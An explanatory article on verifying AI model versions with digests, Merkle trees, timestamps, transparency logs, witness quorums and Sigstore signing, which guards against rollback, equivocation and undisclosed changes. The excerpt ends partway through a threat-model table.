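# Publicly verifiable model provenance: detecting rollback, equivocation and undisclosed changes with published digests

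## Digests, Merkle trees and timestamps for trained models

Publicly verifiable model provenance is a set of methods for checking which version of an AI model someone has received and whether it matches the version its publisher announced. The publisher is whoever releases the model or serves it to others. At a known time, the publisher makes public a digest of the model, a short string of bytes that in practice matches only one exact file. Anyone who later holds a copy can recompute the digest and compare. Cryptographers worked out most of the mathematics around 1990 for dating documents, and internet engineers later applied it to the certificates behind secure websites. A digest only identifies the file's bytes, so a model that was unsafe when released still has a valid digest.

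Suppose a hospital tests a program that reads chest X-rays. In March, staff run it on two thousand old images, compare its findings with those of radiologists, and approve it. By June, the supplier has moved the program to new machines and sent two software updates, but the name on the screen is the same. The hospital wants to know whether it is still using the model it tested. It could repeat the test, but a changed model can agree with the old one on two thousand images and differ on the next. A model with a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs chosen by whoever planted it, would almost certainly pass. Comparing the bytes conclusively answers a narrower question, whether anything in the model file has changed.

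### From a file of weights to a digest

A trained neural network consists of a program and a large set of numbers, called weights, that training has adjusted. Files store the weights as tensors, which are rectangular arrays with one or more dimensions. Seven billion weights at two bytes each take up 14 gigabytes.

The hospital could keep its March copy and compare it with the June file byte by byte, but in a dispute with the supplier, a neutral party would have to hold that copy. Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, considered this arrangement for documents and identified four problems. The keeper can read the document, long documents are slow to send and take a lot of space to store, the keeper may lose or corrupt its copy, and it may collude with a client over the date. To address the first two problems, they had the client submit a hash of the document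 instead.

A cryptographic hash function computes a fixed-length output, called a digest, from an input of any length. The widely used SHA-256 produces a 32-byte digest. A tiny change in the input gives an unrelated digest. For example, when announcing the timestamping tool OpenTimestamps, the Bitcoin developer Peter Todd changed one byte in a block of Bitcoin transactions and recomputed the digest that summarises them. The start of the digest changed from 007ee445 to 87808e5a.

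Haber and Stornetta asked for "collision-free" functions, now usually called collision-resistant, for which nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same output. Such pairs must exist, since there are more possible files than 32-byte strings, but finding one for SHA-256 by trial would take around 2^128 attempts. To stop an outsider from forging a substitute for the March model, it would be enough that nobody can find a second file to match a given first one. But the publisher makes both files, so without collision resistance a dishonest publisher could prepare two models with the same digest, send the good one for testing and ship the other.

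Haber and Stornetta saw some further protection in a forger's need to find a collision between two meaningful documents, since only a minute share of byte strings is readable English. Weight files offer much less of that protection because almost any bytes make valid numbers, and flipping the least significant bits of a few thousand weights rarely affects what a model does.

A digest alone does not show who announced it, so the publisher adds a digital signature, computed with a private key, that anyone can check with the matching public key. The signed statement should include the model's name, version and date along with the digest. The hospital can then show the statement to a regulator, and the supplier can deny signing it only by claiming that somebody stole the key.

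### A Merkle tree over eight tensors

One digest over the whole file would answer the hospital's question. It would not show which part had changed, and nobody could check one part without having the rest. A Merkle tree, which hashes the pieces separately and then hashes the hashes together in pairs, gives both. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, define it exactly: the hash of a leaf is H(0x00 || data), and the hash of an inner node is H(0x01 || left || right), where || means joining byte strings end to end and 0x00 and 0x01 are single bytes. Take a small model with eight tensors, T1 to T8:

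```
                  root
               /        \
          N1234          N5678
         /     \        /     \
       N12     N34    N56     N78
      /  \    /  \   /  \    /  \
     L1  L2  L3  L4 L5  L6  L7  L8
```

L6 is H(0x00 || T6), N56 is H(0x01 || L5 || L6), and so on up to the digest at the top, the Merkle root. If the supplier alters one number in T6, then L6 changes, and so do N56, N5678 and the root above it. The other eleven hashes stay the same. A hospital that kept the eight leaf hashes from March, which take up 256 bytes, can therefore see that the change is in the sixth tensor.

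To prove that T6 belongs to the model with a given root, the publisher supplies T6 and an inclusion proof, which consists of the three sibling hashes L5, N78 and N1234 and is 96 bytes long. The verifier hashes T6 to get L6, hashes L5 and L6 together to get N56, hashes N56 and N78 together to get N5678, then hashes N1234 and N5678 together and compares the result with the published root. The verifier must also know which side each sibling goes on. *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (Bayer, Haber and Stornetta, 1992) gives the number of hashes for N items as the logarithm of N to base 2, rounded up, so a model with a thousand tensors needs ten.

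Without the two prefix bytes, N56 would be H(L5 || L6), which is also the leaf hash of a 64-byte "tensor" containing L5 followed by L6. Someone could then submit four such 64-byte strings and get the same root as the real model of eight tensors. With the prefixes, a leaf and an inner node never have the same hash input. pkg.go.dev's *rfc6962* (2025), which documents a library for certificate logs, defines the same two bytes as constants.

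Each leaf should also cover more than a tensor's raw numbers. The same bytes can fill a table of 1,000 rows and 4,000 columns or one of 4,000 rows and 1,000 columns, and the network would compute something different with each. So a careful publisher hashes the tensor's name, shape and number type along with its contents. Settings outside the weights need digests too. The X-ray program, for example, may store its threshold for flagging an image in a configuration file, and changing that file would change the diagnoses without changing any weights.

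### Committing to weights that stay secret

Many publishers want to commit to a model now and reveal it later, or only to an auditor. They can publish a commitment, which is a value that binds them to particular data without necessarily revealing it. The plain digest H(W) of the weights W is binding, but anyone with a guess at W can hash the guess and compare. An observer may have a leaked copy to test, or a list of public models that the secret one might be, though nobody can guess billions of weights from nothing. Digests of single tensors leak more. If a company builds on a public model and leaves one tensor unchanged, the leaf hash of that tensor identifies the base model. Equal digests leak information even to an observer with no guess. Adams, Cain and colleagues (2001) warn in *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* that two timestamps on identical hashes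 let outsiders infer that the underlying data are the same.

The cure is to mix in a random value r that the publisher keeps secret:

C = H(r || W)

If r is, say, 256 bits long and fresh for every commitment, an observer who guesses W correctly still cannot confirm it, and two commitments to the same model look unrelated. The length of r must be fixed in advance, or the publisher could later count the first bytes of W as part of r and open the same C as a slightly different file. OpenTimestamps also adds a random value by default. According to slides in the archive of FOSDEM, an open-source software conference, it joins a random 128-bit value to a file's hash and hashes the result before sending anything out.

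To open the commitment, the publisher gives the verifier r and W, and the verifier recomputes C. The verifier then has the entire model and can prove to others what the publisher had committed to. A publisher who loses r cannot open the commitment. With a Merkle tree, the publisher can reveal a single tensor instead of the whole model. If each leaf contains its own random value, the publisher can open the sixth tensor by revealing T6, its random value r6 and the three sibling hashes, and the other seven tensors stay hidden. The random values must differ because revealing a shared one would let the verifier test guesses about the other tensors.

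### Proving that a model existed by a certain date

A signed statement can bear any date the signer likes. A timestamp is evidence from elsewhere that data existed by a given time. Haber and Stornetta started from the laboratory notebook, whose numbered, sewn-in pages make it hard to slip in an entry later, and they rebuilt it with hashes. A service receives the nth request, made up of a digest y_n and a client number id_n, and returns a signed certificate:

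C_n = (n, t_n, id_n, y_n; L_n), with L_n = (t_{n−1}, id_{n−1}, y_{n−1}, H(L_{n−1}))

Here t_n is the time, and L_n links the certificate to the previous one. After the next request, the service also tells the client who made that request. The service cannot post-date a document, because the certificate would have to contain digests that the service has not yet received. It cannot back-date one either, because other clients already hold the certificates issued just after the false date, and those do not contain the new digest. The service could still invent a whole false chain, long enough that anyone checking it would give up.

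Haber and Stornetta also offered a scheme without a central service, in which the document's own digest picks, through a pseudorandom generator, k users who must sign it with the date. If half of all users would join in a fraud and k is 100, a cheat has to try about 2^100 digests to find one that picks only accomplices. Haber and Stornetta considered the need for a plausible document at each attempt an extra obstacle. Model weights remove that obstacle, because changing the last bit of one weight gives a new digest and an equally plausible model, so k must be large enough to prevent fraud without it.

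Wide publication is a simpler defense against the false chain. Bayer and colleagues proposed gathering a period's digests into a Merkle tree and printing the root in a newspaper, since libraries in many places keep copies. The company Surety has run such a chain since 1995 and printed its hash in the *New York Times*, according to Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020).

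RFC 3161, an internet standard by Adams and colleagues, goes back to relying on a trusted authority. The client sends a hash, and the authority adds the time and a unique serial number and signs the result. The authority must not examine the hash beyond checking its length, and it must not identify the client in the token. The token therefore doesn't show whose model it concerns, so a publisher who wants to record that must hash a signed statement containing its name. If the authority shuts down in an orderly way, its old tokens stay valid. If someone steals its key, no token signed with that key can be trusted unless other records show which tokens are genuine. Adams and colleagues suggest getting tokens from two authorities as a safeguard.

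Anchoring a digest in a public blockchain removes the need for a timestamping authority. Bitcoin is a ledger in which each block contains the digest of the one before, and computers compete to add blocks by doing calculations that take a lot of computing power. Changing an old block would mean redoing those calculations for it and every later block. OpenTimestamps gathers digests from many users into a Merkle tree and places the root in a single Bitcoin transaction, so timestamping ten thousand files costs no more than timestamping one. Each file's proof lists the hash steps that link it to the block's header. Todd estimated that a block's stated time is probably off by two or three hours at most, and almost certainly by less than a day, which hardly matters to a hospital comparing a model's March and June versions.

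Fassbender (2026), in *Bitcoin-Anchored Temporal Proof for Transparency Services*, applies anchoring to the case of an AI laboratory whose regulator suspects it of registering its weights late and back-dating the claim. The anchor shows that the weights existed no later than a certain block. The document is an unfinished proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force. Fassbender recommends waiting for six blocks, counting the one that contains the digest, but reports that the two services Fassbender runs do not yet check for this.

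All of these methods bound a model's age from one side only. According to Bayer and colleagues, a person can show that something existed *before* a date by causing a public event that depends on it, and that it came *after* a date by including in it something nobody could have predicted. A publisher who puts this morning's public random number into a signed statement proves that the statement is no older than this morning, though the weights may be years old. Panossian (2026) used both techniques in *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM*. The plan of an experiment on language models was given an RFC 3161 timestamp and three OpenTimestamps commitments. Only then did Panossian draw the experiment's random assignment from a public source of random numbers, so readers can check that the plan preceded the assignment.

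Timestamps also become less reliable as attacks on their hash functions improve. In 1991 Haber and Stornetta described the hash function MD4 as reasonably secure, but cryptographers later found collisions for it. The remedy is to timestamp again with a stronger function before the old one is broken. Haber and Stornetta first suggested renewing only the certificate. Bayer and colleagues corrected this by having the new timestamp cover both the document and the certificate, because once collisions are easy to find, the old certificate can match more than one document. A publisher who wants to renew a model's timestamp therefore needs to keep the weights as well as the certificate.

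### Timestamping many models and showing one

These methods don't limit how many models a publisher can timestamp. In March, a company can commit to twenty variants of its X-ray model. In June, when a new set of test images appears, it runs all twenty, finds that the fourteenth does best, and opens only that commitment, calling it "the model we had in March". The timestamp is genuine, but the description falsely implies that the company had only one model in March. Todd made the same point about chat logs, noting that someone who expected a dispute could timestamp two conflicting versions of a conversation and later produce the useful one.

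The features that make timestamps private and free also make it harder to detect a publisher that timestamps twenty different commitments and later reveals only the one that suits it. An RFC 3161 token does not name the client, random values make the commitments look unrelated, and the OpenTimestamps servers described in *A timestamping proof standard* are free and need no registration. Timestamps are most useful when a motive to cheat could arise only later. Haber and Stornetta gave the example of a company that timestamps every document on the day it is written, long before anyone knows which will prove incriminating. A publisher that routinely timestamps every release in this way leaves itself fewer commitments to choose from. Outsiders still need to check that each name and version has only one commitment. That calls for a public log, with consistency proofs that entries have only been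 added and independent witnesses who countersign its state.

### Equivocation, rollback and undisclosed change

Digests help expose rollback, equivocation and undisclosed changes, whether by the publisher or by someone between it and the user. The evidence differs for each.

| Fault | What happens | Evidence that proves it |
|---|---|---|
| Equivocation | Different parties get conflicting versions of what should be one model | Two statements with the publisher's valid signature, the same name and version, and different roots |
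| Rollback | Someone presents an older version as the current one | A signed statement of a newer version, and a later dated statement or delivery that gives the older one as current |
| Undisclosed change | The publisher alters a released model, or how it serves the model, without announcing it | The announced digest, and bytes or a service traceable to the publisher that do not match it |

Two contradictory signed roots are the strongest evidence of the three, because anyone with the public key can check them without trusting the person who found them. They are hard to bring together, though. If the supplier gives one root to the hospital and another to the regulator, each sees a valid signature and has no reason to suspect anything. The signed statement must also identify what the root describes. Fassbender notes that a bare root is 32 bytes that identify neither the log nor its size at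 the time, so two different roots may be two states of one honest log. Similarly, if a model root is signed without a name and version, the publisher can claim that the two roots belong to different products.

Comparing digests alone does not detect rollback, because the old version's digest and signature are genuine and still verify years later. The hospital can detect rollback only if it knows which version should be current, for instance from a dated statement that the publisher renews every week. A publisher who finds a defect in version 3 and openly returns to version 2 has not committed rollback in this sense.

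If a hospital's model file does not match the published digest, the mismatch is enough to convince the hospital of an undisclosed change, but perhaps nobody else, since the hospital could have altered the file itself. A signed delivery note, or the same mismatch in downloads by several independent parties, would convince an outsider. When the model runs on the supplier's servers, the hospital has no file to hash, and the published digest cannot show which model produced the answers it receives unless some further mechanism links those answers to the digest.

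### Harmless conversions change the digest too

A digest mismatch proves that the bytes differ, but the difference may be harmless. For example, the weight 0.15625 is stored as the four bytes 3E 20 00 00 in the usual 32-bit format, as 31 00 in 16-bit half precision, and as 3E 20 in bfloat16, another 16-bit format. The value is exactly the same in all three, but the digests differ. Moving the weights to another file format can also change the digest by reordering the tensors or rewriting the header, even though every number stays the same. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) describes this problem for the records of AI agents, where two systems may hash different bytes for what they treat as the same event. Brömme proposes agreeing on one standard byte form before hashing. For a model, that could mean sorting the tensors by name and writing every number in a fixed layout, so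 that the Merkle root stays the same when the file format changes.

Converting weights to lower precision changes most of them. In half precision, 0.1 becomes 0.0999755859375. Publishers round weights this way to make models smaller and faster, usually with little effect on the answers. The digest cannot be used to confirm that the effect is small, because changing one weight in the fourth decimal place alters the digest as completely as swapping in another model. A publisher who offers a model at several precisions therefore needs a signed digest for each, and a description of the conversion exact enough that someone with the original can repeat it and get the same bytes.

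## Certificate Transparency and the detection of split logs

Certificate Transparency is a system of public logs that have recorded the certificates of secure websites since 2013. Newer logs for software reuse most of its methods, and a log of model digests could do the same.

Certificate Transparency addresses a weakness in how browsers check a site's identity. A site's certificate states that a certain public key belongs to its domain name, and a browser accepts the certificate if it is signed by a certificate authority, an organisation on the browser's trusted list. Any authority on the list can sign for any domain. In July 2011, an intruder at the Dutch authority DigiNotar issued a certificate for google.com, and someone used it to intercept connections from people in Iran to Google's services. Most browsers accepted the certificate because the signature was genuine. DigiNotar discovered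 the break-in that month but did not disclose it, and Google had no way to learn that the certificate existed. The fraud was exposed in late August, when a Gmail user in Iran reported a warning from Chrome, which had a built-in list of Google's real keys. Browser makers removed DigiNotar from their trusted lists, and it went bankrupt in September. Engineers at Google then proposed that authorities enter every certificate in a public log, where domain owners could look for certificates they had not ordered.

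### Authorities, logs, monitors and browsers

A certificate authority sends each new certificate to several logs. Each log returns a signed timestamp, a promise to add the certificate to its Merkle tree, and the website presents these timestamps with the certificate. The browser checks the timestamps and refuses the connection if there are too few. Monitors download every entry, recompute the tree and alert domain owners to new certificates in their names. As Laurie and colleagues point out, none of this stops an authority from issuing a false certificate. An owner who learns of one can press the authority to revoke it, or press browser makers to drop the authority. Several untrustworthy authorities have lost their place in browsers this way, according to *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (2021), an article on the website of Andrew Ayer, who runs the monitor Cert Spotter.

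Domain owners can spot misissued certificates in a log because they know which certificates they ordered. In a log of models, a publisher could likewise recognise an entry made with its stolen key. If the publisher is dishonest, monitors can still see whether the same name and version has more than one digest.

### A consistency proof from three entries to six

From time to time, a log publishes a tree head, a signed statement of its current size and Merkle root. A consistency proof shows that a later tree head extends an earlier one, with the old entries unchanged and in the same order. Suppose a hospital holds a tree head from when the log had three entries, and the log now has six:

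```
   three entries               six entries

       R3                           R6
      /  \                       /      \
    N12   L3                 N1234      N56
    /  \                     /    \     /  \
   L1   L2                 N12    N34  L5   L6
                           / \    / \
                          L1 L2  L3 L4
```

The proof consists of four hashes, L3, L4, N12 and N56, which take up 128 bytes. The hospital first rebuilds the old root from two of them:

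R3 = H(0x01 || N12 || L3)

If the result matches the tree head it kept, N12 and L3 are the genuine old values, because finding others with the same hash is infeasible. It then uses the same two values, with the other two hashes, to rebuild the new root:

N34 = H(0x01 || L3 || L4)
N1234 = H(0x01 || N12 || N34)
R6 = H(0x01 || N1234 || N56)

If R6 also matches, the first three entries are the same in both trees.

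If the log's operator has altered entry 2, which records the March version of the hospital's model, L2 and N12 both change. The old root requires the original N12 and the new root requires the altered one, so no single value passes both checks. The proof also fails if the operator deletes one of the first three entries, swaps two of them or inserts another before them. It does not detect changes made to entries 4 to 6 before the hospital's second visit. If the operator rewrote entry 4 an hour before that visit, only someone holding a tree head of size 4 or 5 could show it.

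According to Laurie and colleagues, a proof contains at most ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 1 hashes, where n is the new size. For a billion entries, that is 31 hashes, or just under a kilobyte. Some proofs are shorter. The proof from four entries to six needs only N56, because the old root is N1234 itself.

### Two histories that both pass every check

Suppose the operator wants the hospital to accept an altered model without the regulator noticing. It can create a split view by keeping two copies of the log. Entry 4 is the digest of the altered model in the hospital's copy and something harmless in the copy shown to everyone else. The operator signs tree heads for both copies and keeps extending both, so the hospital and the regulator continue to receive valid inclusion and consistency proofs. Laurie and colleagues concede that their checks cannot detect a split view and that users must therefore treat each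 log as a trusted third party.

To hide the split, the operator must permanently keep the hospital and the regulator from comparing tree heads. Since the copies differ at entry 4, no consistency proof can link a later tree head of one to a later tree head of the other. If the hospital and the regulator compare two later tree heads of the same size, the different roots prove the split. If the sizes differ, they must also ask the operator for a consistency proof, which it cannot supply. But somebody who controls the hospital's internet connection could prevent the comparison.

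Certificate logs have split by accident. In February 2017, a log run by the security company Venafi restored itself from an out-of-date backup during an outage at Amazon's storage service. For about two minutes it served a tree head that was inconsistent with its later ones, and nine monitors received it. Ayer (2017) posted the two signed tree heads and the invalid consistency proof the log had returned in *Venafi has produced inconsistent STHs*, a message to a mailing list used by browser makers and log operators. Ben Laurie, one of the designers of Certificate Transparency, argued for keeping the log if Venafi could show that it had lost no certificates, since it would then have met the purpose of logging. Ayer replied that an operator cannot take back a signed tree head, so every monitor that came across this one would raise an alarm. He added that a scheme for cancelling tree heads would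 complicate the whole system to excuse a mistake that operators ought to be able to avoid.

Chrome has since applied the stricter view. In November 2020, the certificate authority TrustAsia cloned its production system for a stress test and accidentally connected a test machine to the original. One of its logs signed a tree head for 228,935 entries and, a third of a second later, another for 454,600. Ayer (2020) showed in *Trust Asia 2021 has produced inconsistent STHs* that the smaller tree head did not match the log's earlier entries. Within two weeks, O'Brien (2020) announced in *Retiring TrustAsia Log2020 and Log2021* that Chrome would retire both affected logs.

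A different fault ended Yeti 2022, a log run by the certificate authority DigiCert. On 30 June 2021, Cert Spotter computed a root from the log's first 65,569,149 entries, and it did not match the root DigiCert had signed for that size. Ayer traced the mismatch to entry 65,562,066. By flipping each bit of that entry's correct hash in turn, he found that the hash in the tree differed only in the lowest bit of the first byte. According to agwa.name, DigiCert could not repair the log because it would have needed a certificate that hashes to the damaged value, which is infeasible to find, and it could not sign a second root for a size it had already signed. Google's monitoring had also detected the problem. O'Brien (2021), in *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome*, saw no evidence that DigiCert was at fault, suggested a hardware error or a cosmic ray, and retired the log from 21 July. Websites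 kept working because browsers require timestamps from more than one log.

Ayer's *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures* counts 23 failures from 2016 to 2025, 16 of them fatal to the log. Four of the fatal failures were inconsistent tree heads, and six were certificates that a log had promised to include but never did. The listed causes are mostly software and storage problems, with one security compromise and no deliberate split. This is good evidence that monitors check carefully, but weaker evidence that they would catch an attack. These faults reached the monitors, whereas an operator deceiving one hospital would send the false tree head only to that hospital.

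### Gossip and witnesses

In a gossip protocol, users of a log exchange tree heads and check that they are consistent. Hardly anyone had deployed gossip when *Think Global, Act Local* (Meiklejohn, Kalinnikov and colleagues, 2020) reviewed the proposals. One proposal had browsers send tree heads to web servers, which would pass them to auditors. A large share of the world's web servers would have needed new software, and a server could have used the tree heads to track its visitors. Some other designs had users contact each other directly but did not explain how they would find each other. Others relied on a blockchain, which Meiklejohn and colleagues considered inefficient.

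Another proposal uses witnesses, independent parties that each countersign a tree head after checking that it extends the last one they saw. The log's operator sends each new tree head to all the witnesses. Each witness checks the signature and returns the newest tree head it holds, and the operator must answer with a consistency proof from that tree head to the new one. If the proof is valid, the witness stores the new tree head. If not, it can pass both tree heads and the failed proof to an auditor. Users ask the witnesses for their recent tree heads, which the witnesses sign before sending, and accept the newest one with enough signatures. Witnesses never communicate with each other and do not store the log's entries. Each user can also set a stricter policy, such as requiring a particular witness's signature.

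A monitor detects a split only after it has happened, if at all. A hospital that requires signatures from enough witnesses rejects the false tree head when it arrives.

### How many signatures are enough

Let there be n witnesses, f of them dishonest, and let users accept a tree head only with k signatures. The hospital holds one tree head with k signatures and the regulator holds another. Together they have 2k signatures from only n witnesses, so at least 2k − n witnesses signed both. If that number is greater than f, at least one of them is honest. An honest witness signs two tree heads only after verifying that one extends the other, so the hospital and the regulator have the same history. The condition is therefore

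2k > n + f

With ten witnesses, three of them dishonest, 2k must exceed 13, so k must be at least 7. Six signatures would not be enough, because the three dishonest witnesses could sign both tree heads while three honest ones signed the first and three others signed the second, and no honest witness would see anything wrong. Meiklejohn and colleagues prove the rule for 2f + 1 signatures from 3f + 1 witnesses, which is also 7 of 10 when f = 3.

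Requiring more signatures increases safety but reduces availability. If the three dishonest witnesses refuse to sign, all seven honest ones must be online whenever the hospital wants an update. With 25 witnesses, three of them dishonest, k is 15, so seven of the 22 honest witnesses can be offline. If the hospital required signatures from all ten witnesses, it would be safe even if nine were dishonest, but any one of them could block its updates.

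The derivation assumes that the hospital and the regulator rely on the same witnesses. Suppose each has a list of ten, but only six names appear on both. The hospital can get its seven signatures from the four witnesses that only it lists and three of the shared ones, and the regulator can get seven from its own four and the other three shared ones. A split can then succeed even if every witness is honest. The number f also has to allow for witnesses that would fail together, such as ten machines belonging to one company.

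Meiklejohn and colleagues simulated the protocol on one workstation, adding a 100-millisecond delay to messages. They tested settings modelled on certificate logs, on directories of messaging keys, and on a mixed population of a thousand logs with less reliable witnesses.

| Setting | Witnesses | Signatures required | Share of witnesses assumed dishonest | Minimum uptime | Time for enough witnesses to accept a tree head |
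|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate logs | 25 | 15 | 12.5% | 99% | 0.48 s |
| Messaging keys | 97 | 55 | 12.5% | 85% | 0.30 s |
| Mixed logs | 25 | 16 | 25% | 90% | 3.06 s |

The last setting was slow because too few honest witnesses were online at the first attempt, so the operator had to repeat its request. In all settings, users needed about 0.2 seconds to collect signatures, nearly all of it network delay. They downloaded between 17 and 145 kilobytes when they requested enough tree heads to update half of the logs. Checking a consistency proof in a log of 67 million entries took about six microseconds. Computing power and bandwidth are evidently not obstacles. The harder requirement is for 25 independent organisations to run witnesses with 99% uptime, and a simulation cannot show whether they would.

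### Witnesses in operation in 2026

In 2026, many public witnesses were still test services. In April, Google's published list of its own witnesses had one for development and one for staging, the last stage of testing before full service. Google ran both on a best-effort basis and was still preparing its production witness. The software company Geomys also runs a staging witness, and Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* warns that users may well encounter bugs and that an outage will not page anyone. IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* describes a testing and a staging witness, offered as a courtesy to developers, and commits to supporting the testing one until December 2029. These operators use shared lists of logs, so whoever runs a new log can apply once to reach several witnesses.

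An earlier network consists of 15 small devices called ArmoredWitness, which custodians in different places keep running. transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* acknowledges that a single team at Google is responsible for all of them and calls for more independent operators. A user who worries about that team should count the 15 devices as one witness when applying the quorum rule.

Some newer log designs include witnesses from the start. Sigsum, for example, builds countersigning into the log itself. *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, a tutorial by the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda on a directory of encryption keys, also uses witnesses. The differences it lists between such logs and certificate logs include stronger protection against split views and the fact that users check an inclusion proof, whereas a browser accepts the log's promise of inclusion. A publisher starting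 a model log in 2026 could therefore have it witnessed, but would have trouble finding ten independent witnesses that all promise production-level service.

### The Go checksum database

The existing system most like a model log is the checksum database for the programming language Go, which records released software. Go programs download shared packages of code, called modules, from many authors. Google fetches each module version through its own server and logs the module's name, version and hash in the database. The standard download command, "go get", verifies an inclusion proof for every module it fetches. Valsorda says the database covers the whole ecosystem because authors don't need signing keys or have to do anything extra.

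If an author replaces the code behind version 1.4.2, the new download no longer matches the logged hash, and the go command rejects it. If Google logged a false hash to target one user, the entry would stay in the log, where the author could find it. The independent services gopherwatch and Source Spotter monitor the database and can alert authors to new entries. This protection covers only changes made after Google first logged a version's hash.

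Go modules are public, but a company may not want to publish a list of the models it builds for each client. Replacing the names with random labels would again let the company log twenty digests for one model under twenty labels. Valsorda hides the email addresses in his directory with a verifiable random function, a kind of hash that only the holder of a private key can compute but anyone can check with the public key. The function gives each name exactly one possible label. A client who knows the model's name can ask for the label and its proof, then search the log for every entry with that label. Outsiders cannot discover the names by hashing guesses.

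### An old model keeps a valid inclusion proof

Suppose version 2 of the X-ray model misses a type of fracture and version 3 fixes the fault. In July, someone delivers version 2 to the hospital as the current release. Version 2's inclusion proof is still valid, even against a tree head that all the witnesses signed that morning, because an append-only log keeps its old entries.

Designers of software updaters encountered this kind of rollback early. *Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability* (Hof and Carle, 2017) uses the term "freeze attack" for a server withholding a security update and continuing to offer the outdated, vulnerable version. The Update Framework, a widely used design for secure updates, counters this attack by giving different jobs to different keys. Some keys sign the software, and another signs a short-lived statement that points to the current set of files.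 That key has to sign often, so publishers usually keep it on an internet-connected machine, where it is easier to steal. A thief with only that key can keep users on an old release but cannot sign a new one.

The expiry time limits how long a rollback can last, provided the user's clock is right. The Linux distribution Debian publishes a signed release file that is valid for two weeks, so a malicious download server can hold back an update for at most about that long. A shorter period reduces this delay, but if the publisher's signing system breaks down, users are left without a valid statement sooner.

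Users can also keep a record of what they have seen. Hof and Carle designed a log for Debian's updates in which each computer stores the largest tree head it has received and requires a consistency proof between that tree head and any newer one. A hospital that has seen a log of six entries will therefore reject one with five. In The Update Framework, clients likewise refuse any version number lower than the last one they accepted. A stored record does not help a hospital that has just installed the program, or one that an attacker cut off before version 3 appeared, so such hospitals also need the expiry time.

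The tree itself can hold the pointer to the latest version. CONIKS, a 2015 system for checking messaging users' encryption keys, arranges its tree by user name instead of by date. Each name has one position, and a proof for that position under the latest root gives the current key. Each user's software regularly checks that the key at their position is correct. Meiklejohn and colleagues credit CONIKS with being the first system to let users monitor their own keys directly, but object that it rebuilds the whole tree for every update and has no protocol for comparing roots between users.

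Their alternative, Mog, stores a small log of all past values at each name's position. The most recent value is the rightmost leaf, and an inclusion proof shows whether a leaf is rightmost. With three versions of a model, this log has the same shape as the three-entry tree above. The proof for version 3 is N12, on the left. The proof for version 2 has L1 on the left and L3 on the right. A hash on the right means that a newer version exists.

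An operator could still show an altered model in one edition of such a directory and remove it from the next. To rule that out, a user has to check every edition since their last visit. Meiklejohn and colleagues found that with a new edition every second, a user who had been away for a year needed a 9.7-gigabyte proof that took 3.6 minutes to verify. With hourly editions, the proof was 5.5 megabytes and took about a tenth of a second to verify. Hourly editions would be enough for models, since publishers release them infrequently.

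Each of these proofs refers to a tree head, which can itself be old. The monitoring tool in the first version of Valsorda's directory accepted any correctly signed tree head, so the server could have hidden recent entries by serving a tree head that predated them. He recommends checking the time in the witnesses' signatures, which took 15 more lines of code.

Even when the log's answer is up to date, an attacker can use what Hof and Carle call a hidden version. The attacker releases a backdoored version 1.2.1 to the victim alone and a clean version 1.3.0 to everyone immediately afterwards. The victim received what was then the latest version, and all the proofs are valid. But version 1.2.1 stays in the log, and monitors can notice that the two releases were unusually close together. Hof and Carle therefore propose releasing on a fixed schedule, or raising an alarm when updates follow each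 other too quickly. Their log also contains the source code, so an investigator can read what changed. A monitor of a model log would have only the digest of the extra version, and would have to ask the publisher or the victim for the weights.

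## Signing models with Sigstore

Sigstore is a set of tools and public services for signing open-source software, and engineers at Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer have extended it to models. A publisher logs in to an ordinary account, signs a release with a key that it discards minutes later, and enters the signature in a transparency log called Rekor. The publisher therefore doesn't have to guard a signing key for years, and anyone can look up what the account has signed. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works for models and measures the overhead.

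### From the publisher's login to the hospital's check

Suppose the supplier has finished version 3 of the X-ray model, a directory of several files. An engineer starts the signing program and logs in through an identity provider such as Google or Microsoft. The provider returns an identity token, a signed statement that she controls a certain account. The token proves only that somebody logged in to the account, and everyone who later relies on the signature has to trust the provider not to give tokens to the wrong person. An automated training job can also have its own identity.

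The program generates a pair of keys and keeps the private one in memory, never on disk. It sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority, with a signature to prove that it holds the private key. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate, typically valid for ten minutes, that ties the key to the account. It also records the certificate in a public log. The certificate proves that the key's holder passed the login. Users have to trust Fulcio because it could issue a certificate in anyone's name.

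The program then hashes the files, lists each file's path and digest in a manifest, and signs the manifest as a whole. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from an industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), advises against signing each file separately, partly because users would have to collect and check many signatures. Separate signatures would also let someone combine validly signed files from two different releases. The manifest's signature proves that the key's holder approved these exact bytes, but users must still trust the engineer and her machine to have signed the bytes that training produced.

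Next, the program sends the signature, the certificate and the digest of what it signed to Rekor, which returns an inclusion proof. The proof shows that the signature is open to public inspection, provided the log's operator keeps only one version of the log. Because the certificate will have expired by the time most users see it, they also need a reliable signing time to check that the signature was made during the ten minutes when the certificate was valid. Rekor used to sign the time itself, but according to Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA*, the log's second version leaves this to a separate timestamp authority. The manifest, signature, certificate and proofs go into a small file called a bundle, which the supplier publishes next to the model.

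The hospital downloads both and can check them offline. Its program recomputes the digests, compares them with the manifest, and verifies the signature, the certificate, the signing time and the inclusion proof. This requires the public keys of Sigstore's services, which the program gets in advance through The Update Framework.

The hospital must also tell the program which account and provider to expect. In many cases, as Sigstore warns, anyone can open an account and sign with it, so a valid signature from an unknown account proves very little. Sigstore's *The Importance of Verification* recommends that publishers announce their signing account somewhere only trusted people can edit, such as the project's README file. A model's README often sits beside the weights on a model hub, a website where publishers share models, and anyone who can replace the weights there can probably replace the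 README too. The hospital would do better to take the account name from its contract with the supplier.

Sigstore's *Threat Model* works out what an attacker could do after taking over each party.

| Party under the attacker's control | What the attacker could do | Who might notice |
|---|---|---|
| The publisher's account | Sign any model that the account may sign | The publisher, if it watches the log for its own name |
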